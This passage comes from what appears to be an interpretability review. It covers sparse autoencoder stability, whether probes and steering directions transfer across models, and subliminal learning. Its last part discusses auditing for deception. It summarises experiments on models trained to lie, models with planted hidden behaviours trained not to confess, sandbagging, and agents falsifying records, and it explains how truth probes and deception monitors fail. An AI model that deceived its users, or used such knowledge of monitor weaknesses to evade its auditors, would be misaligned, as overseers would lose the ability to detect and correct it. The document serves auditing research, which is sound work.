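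Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words. A single training run can therefore miss features that a researcher would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

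If two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model share 42% of their features, then a 40% overlap between autoencoders trained on two different networks is no evidence that the networks differ.

### Can training make the features stable?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, replied that the instability is partly avoidable. They adapted a theorem about sparse codes to show that only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its features, if every activation is an exact sum of k features, different combinations of k features always give different sums, and the data include enough of these combinations. TopK autoencoders come closest to these conditions because they fix k.

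On artificial data with 16 true features, a TopK autoencoder recovered the dictionary with a score of 0.97, while a standard autoencoder scored 0.63. On language model activations, separately trained TopK autoencoders had an average similarity of 0.80 after matching.

That doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose. An average of 0.80 would result if 60% of the features matched perfectly and the other 40% had partners with a similarity of 0.5. The theorem's guarantee is also impractical, because it assumes k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features, which for 64 active features out of 16,384 comes to more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

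In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 to learn what the unstable features are. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. Many features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between. The average is higher than the rate Paulo and Belrose found, but this study used smaller dictionaries and matched features by their decoder vectors alone.

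Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often covered phrases and meanings.

The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space, like different pairs of axes drawn on one plane, so they weren't simply noise. The claim that a particular vector is a feature may fail in the next run even though the activations still vary within the same space. That space is broad, with an effective dimension around 60% of the whole layer, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance.

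Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from several runs and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialise new autoencoders. The new autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost as well as the earlier ones and contained fewer unstable features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead proposes penalising large weights. That fits Braun and colleagues' result that the smallest-weight solutions to a task share the same hidden layer up to rotation.

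Song and colleagues argue that a feature found in every autoencoder run more likely reflects the data distribution than an accident of training. But all the runs use activations from one network, so a stable feature could equally be a peculiarity of that network. To tell these apart, researchers have to retrain the network too. *PhysSAE* (2026) did so for small networks that solve equations from physics. Autoencoders trained on the same network found quite different features, with an average similarity of about 0.35, but by the paper's measure, causal effects stayed about as localised when the networks were retrained.

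### When the scores mislead

All these comparisons rely on a score for how well one set of features matches another set or known concepts. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues tested the standard scores on artificial features that they built to have a known relation to the true concepts. Every score failed in at least one common situation.

The most widely used measure is the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each concept with its best-matching feature and averages the correlations. (The mean canonical correlation is a different measure, which compares whole spaces.) It is misleading when concepts are correlated. Suppose being true and being widely believed have a correlation of 0.9 across a set of statements. A feature that adds the two would have a correlation of about 0.97 with each, so it would look like a feature for truth alone.

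The score also rises when there are many features to choose from. For m random features and n examples, the best match with any concept has a correlation of roughly √((2 log m)/n). With 16,384 features, that is 0.14 for 1,000 examples and 0.44 for 100, even though the features are unrelated to the concept. Comparisons between dictionaries have a similar problem, except that n is the width of the layer. Random features would rarely reach a similarity of 0.7 in a layer as wide as GPT-2's, but with 512 features in a layer of width 64, the best random match would be close to 0.4. A similarity of about 0.35 is therefore weak evidence of a real match unless the layer is wide.

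A second score, which measures whether each feature predicts only one concept, was perfect even when the features had lost nine of ten concepts. A third, which measures how well a linear probe recovers the concepts, was the most robust, but it can't distinguish features that each represent one concept from features that mix several.

A feature can also score well without behaving as expected. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, labelled generated sentences with their tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two language models. Most features predicted only one concept, but steering a single feature often changed several.

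The table shows what each control can establish. A finding passes if it is clearly stronger than in the randomised version or reappears after retraining.

| Control | If the finding passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise all the network's weights | Training produced it. It may still reflect data that every trained network would learn from | The input text, the architecture or the method is enough to produce it |
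| Randomise everything except the token vectors | Later layers add something to the token vectors | The token vectors may already hold it, so it may reflect which words occur |
| Randomise parts of the sparse autoencoder | The learned features do better than arbitrary ones | The method's scores are poor evidence, but the network may still have the structure |
| Give a probe random labels for each word | The probe isn't just memorising words | Either the probe memorises, or the network represents words very clearly |
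| Compare with fixed word vectors | The network makes information from the context easier to extract | The property depends mostly on the words, which is a fact about the language, or the probe failed to extract more |
| Retrain only the sparse autoencoder | The feature doesn't depend on the method's random start, but it may come from the network or from its data | The method chose among several descriptions of the same activations, or the feature is an artefact |
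| Retrain the network on the same text | The data and the training procedure produce it reliably | It belongs to one network, provided that the method gives stable results when repeated on a single network |
| Score random features in the same way | The match is better than chance, though correlated concepts can still inflate it | The score says nothing about the network or the data |

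## Does a finding in one model carry over to another?

Retraining a network shows whether a finding depends on one training run, but few researchers can afford to retrain a large language model. They usually study one model and hope the result holds for others. The claim that a truth direction "transfers" can mean three things, which the theorems support to different degrees.

| Claim | On the last layer | In hidden layers |
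|---|---|---|
| The other model also has a truth direction | Follows if the models are distribution-equivalent, and approximately if their logit distance is small | Does not follow from predictions |
| A fitted linear map converts one model's direction into one that works in the other | Follows if the models are distribution-equivalent. For a small logit distance, the proof covers only probes | Does not follow from predictions |
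| One model's vector and threshold work in the other unchanged | Does not follow, even for distribution-equivalent models | Does not follow |

The last-layer entries assume that the models share a vocabulary and satisfy the diversity condition.

When an exact map exists, it is easy to find. In the earlier two-dimensional example, model 2's vectors for contexts 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5), and model 1's are (2, 1) and (1, 0). The only matrix that converts model 2's two vectors into model 1's turns (u, v) into (2u, u + v). It also turns model 2's vector for context 3, (0, 1), into (0, 1), which is model 1's vector for that context. Context 3 wasn't used to find the matrix, so this prediction could have failed.

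The fit on contexts 1 and 2 was guaranteed to succeed, because there is always a matrix that maps two independent vectors in the plane to any other two, even if the models have nothing in common. In a layer with 4,096 entries, an exact fit is likewise guaranteed for up to 4,096 contexts with independent vectors. The evidence therefore comes from contexts not used in the fit.

### Using a vector unchanged

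There is no reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to share coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both have the same width and number of layers, so a probe from one can be applied directly to the other's activations. Probes transferred this way scored no better than chance.

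Transfer is different between a base model and its chat version, because post-training starts from the base model's weights and the chat model inherits its coordinates. This is probably why Du could steer base and post-trained models with the same truth direction. Inherited coordinates don't guarantee that a direction will transfer, though, since the base model's refusal direction had only a limited effect after post-training.

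### Converting a vector with a fitted map

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between hidden layers of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They ran text through the early layers of one model, converted the activations with the map, and fed them to the later layers of the other model to finish the prediction. If the map were exact, the combination would predict as well as the second model on its own. The table shows the average loss per token, where lower is better.

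| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller starts, larger finishes | Larger starts, smaller finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The combinations had 8–39% more loss than the finishing model alone. The best was GPT-2 small feeding GPT-2 medium, which did about as well as GPT-2 small alone, so the map lost little of what the small model had computed. In the Gemma pair, the same arrangement did much worse than either model.

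Chen and colleagues also carried over vectors that make Gemma 2 reply in another language. For some languages the converted vector worked about as well as the model's own, but for others it hardly worked. The vectors tended to work better for languages with more text, which is similar to Merullo and colleagues' finding that models encode a relation linearly only after it appears often enough in their training data.

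These pairs share a developer, a tokenizer and training data. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* covers a harder case, chat models from three families (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B). The researchers fitted affine maps between the models' middle layers on 12,800 Wikipedia texts, without concept labels. To transfer a steering direction, they multiplied it by the map from the old model to the new one. To transfer a probe, they fitted a second map from the new model to the old one, so that the old probe could score the new model's activations. They needed two maps because a matrix between spaces of different widths has no inverse.

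They tested truthfulness and sentiment on all six ordered pairs of models, which makes twelve cases. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so a useless probe scores 0.5. In all twelve cases, the converted probe kept 81–91% of the advantage over 0.5 that the new model's own probe had. For example, if the new model's own probe scored 0.97, a converted probe that kept 85% of the advantage would score 0.90. Converted steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the new model's own direction, and did worse than the converted probes in eleven of the twelve cases.

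The gap between probes and steering is less clear than it looks from these figures. AUROC can't rise above 1, so good probes get similar scores. On a scale without that ceiling, the converted probes kept 65–79% and still beat steering in nine cases. By the thresholds the researchers set in advance, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive. The maps were also imperfect, explaining 48–70% of the variation in activations on new Wikipedia text but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

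Other studies found that converted steering vectors work, usually with some loss. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) steered larger models with vectors from smaller ones, but compared the result with no steering. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compared converted vectors with the model's own and found that the model's own were stronger in most settings.

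*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its map on token vectors instead of activations, and used it to transfer steering vectors between Llama 3 models and between GPT-2 models. In the theory, token vectors convert by the rule for probes, which matches the rule for directions only if the map between the models is a rotation or reflection, apart from an overall scale. The method's success suggests that the maps within these families are close to rotations, which linear identifiability doesn't require.

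### Comparing angles instead of fitting a map

Earlier methods, such as one by Oozeer and colleagues in 2025, train a separate map for every pair of models. Bakker and Louizos instead choose a few hundred example texts as anchors, run them through each model, and describe any new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the width of the model. A probe trained on one model's angles can then be used on another's without labeled data from the new model.

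The table gives AUROC as a percentage for probes on these angles. The tasks were to identify the correct answer to a two-choice question, detect unsafe replies, and predict from the first 128 tokens whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct.

| Task | Probe trained on the model itself | Probe carried over from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU (general knowledge) | 96.2 | 96.2 |
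| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Correct solution, MATH | 81.8 | 78.0 |

Linear identifiability would not explain this success even if these models made the same predictions, because models that do so can still have different angles. Their hidden layers seem to be more similar than the theorem requires, but the similarity is rough. When Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and tried to match them across models from their distances alone, they got 21% right, compared with 0.16% for guessing.

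The failures show that two of the claims in the first table are distinct, because two models can both represent a property even when a probe trained on one doesn't detect it in the other. On TruthfulQA, every probe transferred from another model to Llama 3.2 3B scored near chance, although a probe trained on Llama itself did well. Probes for correct maths solutions scored 52 when transferred to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored almost 79.

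Llama 3.2 3B was also the least accurate of the models on TruthfulQA. Across the question sets, the more accurate a model was, the better a carried-over probe identified the right answers. A separate probe for the option a model is about to choose carried over almost perfectly, at 98–100. So the carried-over "truth" probes may partly detect the model's choice, which usually matches the truth only if the model is accurate. That would fit Valer and colleagues' finding that a probe can follow a model's answers more closely than the facts.

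### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that separately trained neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall. If the hypothesis is right, a direction that appears in every capable model reflects the world behind the data, and would also appear in models trained on quite different data.

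Huh and colleagues measured how similarly two models represent the same inputs. For each input, they found the other inputs with the most similar vectors in each model, and counted how many of these neighbours the models had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks agreed more with each other. Huh and colleagues also used Wikipedia images and their captions to compare vision models with language models, and found that better language models agreed more with the vision models. They suggested that few representations can serve many tasks at once, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one.

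Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many of the measurements behind such claims favour large models. Measures that use all pairs of inputs, such as centred kernel alignment, give unrelated representations a positive score that grows with the width of the model and shrinks with the number of inputs. Researchers also often report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024, so the best match rises with depth by chance.

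Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling how inputs are matched between models and recomputing the score. After the correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared from the measures that use all pairs of inputs. Inputs still had similar neighbours across models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

That conclusion is also disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting the best match over layers can remove a real trend. When they compared middle layers or last layers instead, similarity still rose with the size of the language model after correction, so they consider the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that relations between inputs converge beyond local neighbourhoods, but that the trend weakens as the test for agreement on distances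 becomes stricter.

None of these measures establishes whether a direction carries over. Stretching one axis can change every input's neighbours without changing the accuracy of linear probes. Conversely, Shi and colleagues point out that a nonlinear change to all distances keeps every input's neighbours the same if it preserves the order of those distances, and there may then be no linear map from one model's vectors to the other's. Direct tests of probes and steering are better evidence for the claims in the first table.

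### Shared data, architecture or ancestry?

Similar models usually have much in common besides the world they describe. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights had a centred kernel alignment of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models. So part of the similarity between models must come from their architecture and inputs, not from learning. However, the figures are hard to compare with a true zero because the measure's chance level depends on width.

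A linear map can work between models with different architectures. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted maps between five models, using 128 texts for each map. One of the models was Mamba, which processes text without the attention mechanism that transformers use. To test each map, the paper converted the vector of a new text and checked whether the nearest of 32 candidate vectors in the other model came from the same text. It did in 70–97% of cases, against 3% by chance, and the best map connected Mamba to a transformer. Picking one text out of 32 is a fairly easy test, though, so it is weaker evidence that a fine distinction would survive the conversion.

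Findings can also carry over between models trained on text in different languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used separate models for English, French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. The researchers fitted a rotation on translated sentences, then used it to insert the English model's activations for a fact, such as a country's capital, into the other models. This recovered most of the effect of inserting a model's own activations. The rotation also worked for relations not used to fit it. Texts in different languages still describe the same countries and capitals, so the similarity could come from the shared world or from shared statistics of what people write about it.

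### Subliminal learning

Shared ancestry matters most in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to the trait, they trained a student model on the sequences, and the student came to prefer owls too. This happened mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights. They explained it with a theorem showing that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction.

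Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a single direction. They found that training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's. Adding the student's shift to the original model reproduced the trait, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of it. One model's vector works unchanged in the other in this case because both are copies of the same model.

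The number sequences carried little information between model families. Blank and colleagues steered OLMo 3 with its own vector for a trait, then measured how well it predicted numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait. Steering made the predictions worse. Both models can have a direction for liking cats, but the directions' side effects on the probabilities of numbers differ. If the models were distribution-equivalent, corresponding last-layer directions would change each logit by the same amount in both models, including the logits of numbers.

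Later work weakened the claim that teacher and student must have the same starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what the two had in common. The table shows the share of students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
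|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In Pythia, shared starting weights helped transfer far more than a shared order of training data. But in a set of OLMo models, students that shared their teacher's starting weights but not its training corpus did no better than students that shared neither. Which factor matters more may therefore depend on the model family. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the students' ability to predict text.

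Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its text. The trait then passed between different models, and copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. This is probably because probabilities mean the same thing in every model with the same vocabulary, while the traces in a sequence of numbers depend on the teacher's internal structure. When the researchers left animal names out of the training loss, the transfer fell sharply, although the training text had never mentioned the animal.

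Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it disappeared when training adjusted all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia when they trained all the weights.

### Stating what a claim covers

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues recommend that researchers specify, for every interpretability claim, the exact quantity it is about (the estimand), which changes to the model they may make to measure it, and which other explanations the evidence can't rule out. In their refusal example, an accurate probe supports an associational claim, that certain activations predict refusal. Successful steering supports an interventional claim, though the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. A counterfactual claim is about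 which change in activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that worked, and that change may not work on any other prompt.

Evidence that a feature is associated with a behavior doesn't establish that intervening on the feature would change the behavior, and this holds across models too. If a probe converted from one model detects refusal in a second, we still don't know whether the converted direction would steer the second model.

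Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also suggest that how precisely a representation must be identified depends on its use. Classifying inputs requires knowing the representation only up to an affine map. Steering requires finding the right subspace, and editing a single fact requires isolating individual components. This ordering fits the finding that probes carried over more reliably than steering directions.

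### A procedure for testing transfer

The following steps combine the theory with the controls in these experiments.

1. State the claim so that it could fail. For example: "Adding the converted refusal direction at layer 14 of model 2 raises its refusal rate on 200 new prompts by at least half as much as model 2's own direction does." A success would still leave open whether other directions do the same. It would also cover only the language of the prompts, since Qwen 2.5's refusal direction from Tajik prompts did little even in Tajik.

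2. Fit maps in both directions on ordinary text, without labels for the concept. Use several times as many contexts as the layer has entries, or penalise large weights and choose the penalty on separate texts.

3. Test the maps on contexts that played no part in the fit, including texts about the concept. A map that works on Wikipedia may work much less well on questions about common misconceptions. Near-duplicates between the two sets make the test too easy. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) avoids this by testing on concepts whose word stems don't appear among those used for fitting.

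4. Convert the probe and the steering direction by their separate rules, and compare each with the second model's own version. For steering, also try a random direction with the same side effects on unrelated text, and a direction converted by a map fitted on shuffled pairs. If these controls work as well, the map has carried nothing specific to the concept.

5. If the models share a vocabulary, compare their logits as well as the KL divergence between them, since a small divergence doesn't guarantee that probes carry over. Then steer both models with corresponding directions and compare how each logit changes. Two vectors can have the same effect on refusal and different effects on everything else, as the number sequences show. If the vocabularies differ, compare only the tokens that they share, bearing in mind that no theorem covers this case yet.

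6. Repeat the test after either model changes. Bakker and Louizos trained safety probes on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and then fine-tuned the models on refusal data. The probes on angles held up better than ordinary probes, so the choice of coordinates affects how soon a probe goes out of date. Re-test each concept separately, because one direction can survive post-training while another does not, as in Du's comparison.

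## What can an audit learn from a direction that outputs do not show?

Developers and outside evaluators audit models to find out whether they have dangerous or unwanted tendencies, such as deceiving their users. A deceptive model may give reassuring answers, so auditors would like to read the truth from its activations instead. The identifiability results cast doubt on this plan:

1. Some findings, such as the scores of a linear probe on the last layer, hold in every distribution-equivalent model once the researcher converts the probe.
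2. Imagine an honest model and a deceptive model that are distribution-equivalent.
3. Any finding of this kind therefore holds in both models or in neither.
4. So the finding can't tell an auditor which model is deceptive.

The reasoning is sound, but it concerns an unusual pair of models.

### Models that agree everywhere act alike

A language model acts only through the tokens it produces, including the commands it sends as an agent. Two models that give every token the same probability in every context will write the same replies and send the same commands equally often. If we call one deceptive and the other honest, and the deceptive one would leak a password in one conversation out of a thousand, so would the honest one. Users would then have no reason to prefer either, and it isn't clear why we should call only one of them deceptive.

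Two networks with the same predictions but different weights generally respond differently to further training, because each training step depends on the weights. An auditor who wants to know how a model will behave after more training therefore needs to know more than its current predictions.

If a model won't be modified further, the danger lies in contexts that nobody tested, because models can agree on ordinary inputs and differ on rare triggers. Suppose the honest and the deceptive model agree on every context in a test set but not elsewhere. If the tested contexts are diverse enough, then for any last-layer probe that flags the deceptive model on some of them, there is a last-layer probe that flags the honest model on the same ones. Adding a probe to the existing tests therefore doesn't help tell the two models apart.

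### A cheaper way to learn the distribution

No auditor knows a model's whole predictive distribution. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of the requests it receives, n tests chosen at random from those requests all miss the problem with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 100,000, then 10,000 tests miss it 90% of the time, and an auditor needs about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a service that handles ten million requests a day, the model would misbehave about 100 times daily.

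Reading probabilities is more efficient than reading replies. If a model would answer "yes" to some question 0.1% of the time, an auditor would need to sample about a thousand replies to see one "yes", but can compute the probability from the logits in a single run. A last-layer direction can also measure, in a single run, a concept that no single token expresses. For instance, a relational probe gives the log odds of an answer without the auditor asking the question. Such a direction is useful because no auditor has the complete table of next-token probabilities, which would already contain the same information.

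The auditor fits the probe on contexts where someone asked the question, then assumes that the same linear relation holds in contexts where no one asked it. If a model answers differently after a rare trigger, that assumption may fail in the contexts that matter most. It is therefore safer to use the scores to choose which contexts to test next than to use them in place of testing.

### Hidden layers can differ when predictions do not

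The sceptical argument doesn't apply to hidden layers, because a network's predictions don't determine them, as the Paris example showed. A hidden-layer finding can therefore reveal something about how one network reaches its answers, such as whether it works out the correct answer before it gives a wrong one.

This extra information is less reliable. A probe that works on one model may fail on another that behaves identically, so auditors have to validate it again for each model. Failing to find a direction is also weak evidence that the network lacks the information. An auditor who found no truth direction in the second Paris network might conclude that it couldn't tell true statements from false ones, although its next layer does so perfectly.

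### A probe that follows the answers follows the lies

A truth probe is useful to an auditor mainly when the model outputs something false that its activations contradict. A relational probe can't help then, because it follows the model's answers. Training on human labels doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the model answers honestly on every training example, the correct label always matches the model's answer, so the data don't determine which of the two the probe has learned.

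*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested this with a small game. A system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Each prompt also gives a fresh code, such as "reply L if the value is 0, or K if the value is 1", so the probe can't succeed by recognising a fixed letter. Some models learned the game through rewards, and others only received an instruction to deceive rivals.

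Jayabahu then trained linear probes to predict the secret bit. Some were trained only on ally trials, where the bit and the expected answer match, and others on both ally and rival trials. The table shows each probe's AUROC on new rival trials at the final layer. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair of trials backwards.

| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
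|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards with a different step and batch size | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |

An auditor with only the first kind of probe might conclude that reward training had erased the truth from Gemma's activations, but the second kind recovers it perfectly. The low scores follow if the probe tracks the expected answer, because on rival trials that answer is always the opposite of the bit. A probe that predicts the answer with an AUROC of 0.994 must therefore score 0.006 on the bit. The third row is an exception because that model gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so its answer was false about half the time.

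The probe trained on both kinds of trial also saw about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels. The prompt states the bit outright, so the successful probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. When Jayabahu made models infer the bit, none of them deceived reliably. An auditor of a real model would also need correctly labelled examples of that model lying, which requires having already caught it lying.

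The perfect scores at the final layer are consistent with the sceptical argument. A normalisation step separates this layer from the context vector in the softmax formula. If the bit can still be read linearly after that step, and the model meets the diversity condition, then the bit is also a weighted sum of log ratios between next-token probabilities. Someone with all the probabilities could recover it without seeing any activations, probably from small differences among tokens that the model would almost never produce. An auditor with only the replies, which were false, could not recover it without knowing which trials involved rivals.

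Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe can create apparent differences between conditions. Across 14 versions of the system prompt with the same Llama weights, probes retrained on each version's ally trials scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single fixed probe, trained on a reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, although both scored perfectly on new ally trials. An auditor who compares successive versions of a model with retrained probes could mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

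### Do truth probes work on unfamiliar statements?

Auditors need truth probes to work on statements unlike their training examples, and researchers have doubted that they do. In a critique that first appeared in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann examined truthfulness probes trained by Azaria and Mitchell. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) recounts that these probes failed even on negated versions of their own training statements. The second Paris network would produce this failure, because a probe trained on its activations for statements without "not" would learn to read the first entry and would then misclassify every negated statement.

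Such a failure could come from the probe or from the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tries to distinguish these causes by training and testing new probes on the unfamiliar versions of the statements. If true and false statements are still hard to separate, the probe's narrow training can't be the reason. The paper concludes that the representations of truthfulness themselves depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text. This is a particular problem for audits, because statements about a model's own plans or about events in a new deployment are unlikely to resemble much that the model has seen.

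*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a linear probe for each dataset, tested it on the others, and found that the probes transferred poorly. It also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and found that probes for different tasks used almost entirely different entries of the activations.

The second result is less general than it seems, at least for the last layer. Equivalent models can differ by an invertible linear map that mixes the entries, so a probe that uses only a few entries in one model may need all of them in another. The poor transfer is more robust, because a probe converted to an equivalent model keeps its scores on every task. It suggests that there may be no single truth direction for an auditor to find, only directions that work for particular kinds of question.

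### Deception probes

A deception probe is meant to detect whether a model is deceiving someone, rather than whether a statement is true. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such probes in 2025 on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. Jayabahu reports that the probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on examples of strategic deception outside the training data. He also cites two later studies with far lower scores. In one, the average across four models fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that never trained against the probe, and in the other, it was 0.374 for models prompted to deceive. He doesn't show that the ambiguity he describes between truth and expected answer explains either result.

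*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) measured how well deception probes transfer between datasets, using Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Probes trained on one of six datasets and tested on the others had an average AUROC of 0.732 at layer 40, and 0.648 and 0.716 at the two other layers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.732 is better than guessing, but it scores an honest example higher than a deceptive one about a quarter of the time.

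In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive arguments that Llama and Qwen models had written about factual questions. The probes' accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion weights, 70–80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason. They also counted the directions that encoded deception by repeatedly training a probe and deleting its direction from the activations. They found 20 in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in two larger models.

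A model can have 100 directions for deception without having 100 concepts of deception. Suppose a deceptive argument slightly raises each of 100 entries of the activations. Each entry alone gives some evidence of deception, and deleting one leaves the other 99. Some directions may also track things that tend to accompany deceptive arguments, such as a more emphatic style. In either case, an auditor who ablates one deception direction and sees deceptive behavior fall can't conclude that the model has lost the ability to represent deception.

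A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests whether AI agents deceive their users under pressure, and includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the alarm threshold set so that 2% of harmless turns would trigger it, the probe caught 56.8% of the records in which the agent had falsified something. With the threshold set at 1%, it caught 18.9%.

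Even a 2% false-alarm rate per turn is high for an agent that works for a long time. If a task has 20 harmless turns and the false alarms are independent, about one in three honest runs would trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33). At 1%, about one in five would. Most runs are presumably honest, so most alarms would be false, and people would have to check them.

The agents in this experiment were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of Gemini's record. The probe therefore used GLM to measure the text, and it couldn't have detected anything inside Gemini that didn't show there. An honest agent and a deceptive one that produced the same record would get the same score. This may make the probe useful, because an auditor can use it to monitor a model without having that model's weights.

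### Audits with and without access to internals

Researchers have tested whether access to a model's internals helps auditors in practice by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes some earlier results. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective related to exploiting its reward. Taylor and colleagues found that access to a model's outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare activations before and after fine-tuning, and it inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

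Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted the behaviour by training the model either on example conversations that showed it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a harsher one that explicitly penalised confessions.

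The auditor, an AI agent (Claude Haiku 4.5), could chat with the model and use one extra tool or set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Needs the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
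| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the reply begins, with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Records of tests by another auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. Without that help, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of their runs, agents that had the plain text-completion tool never used it.

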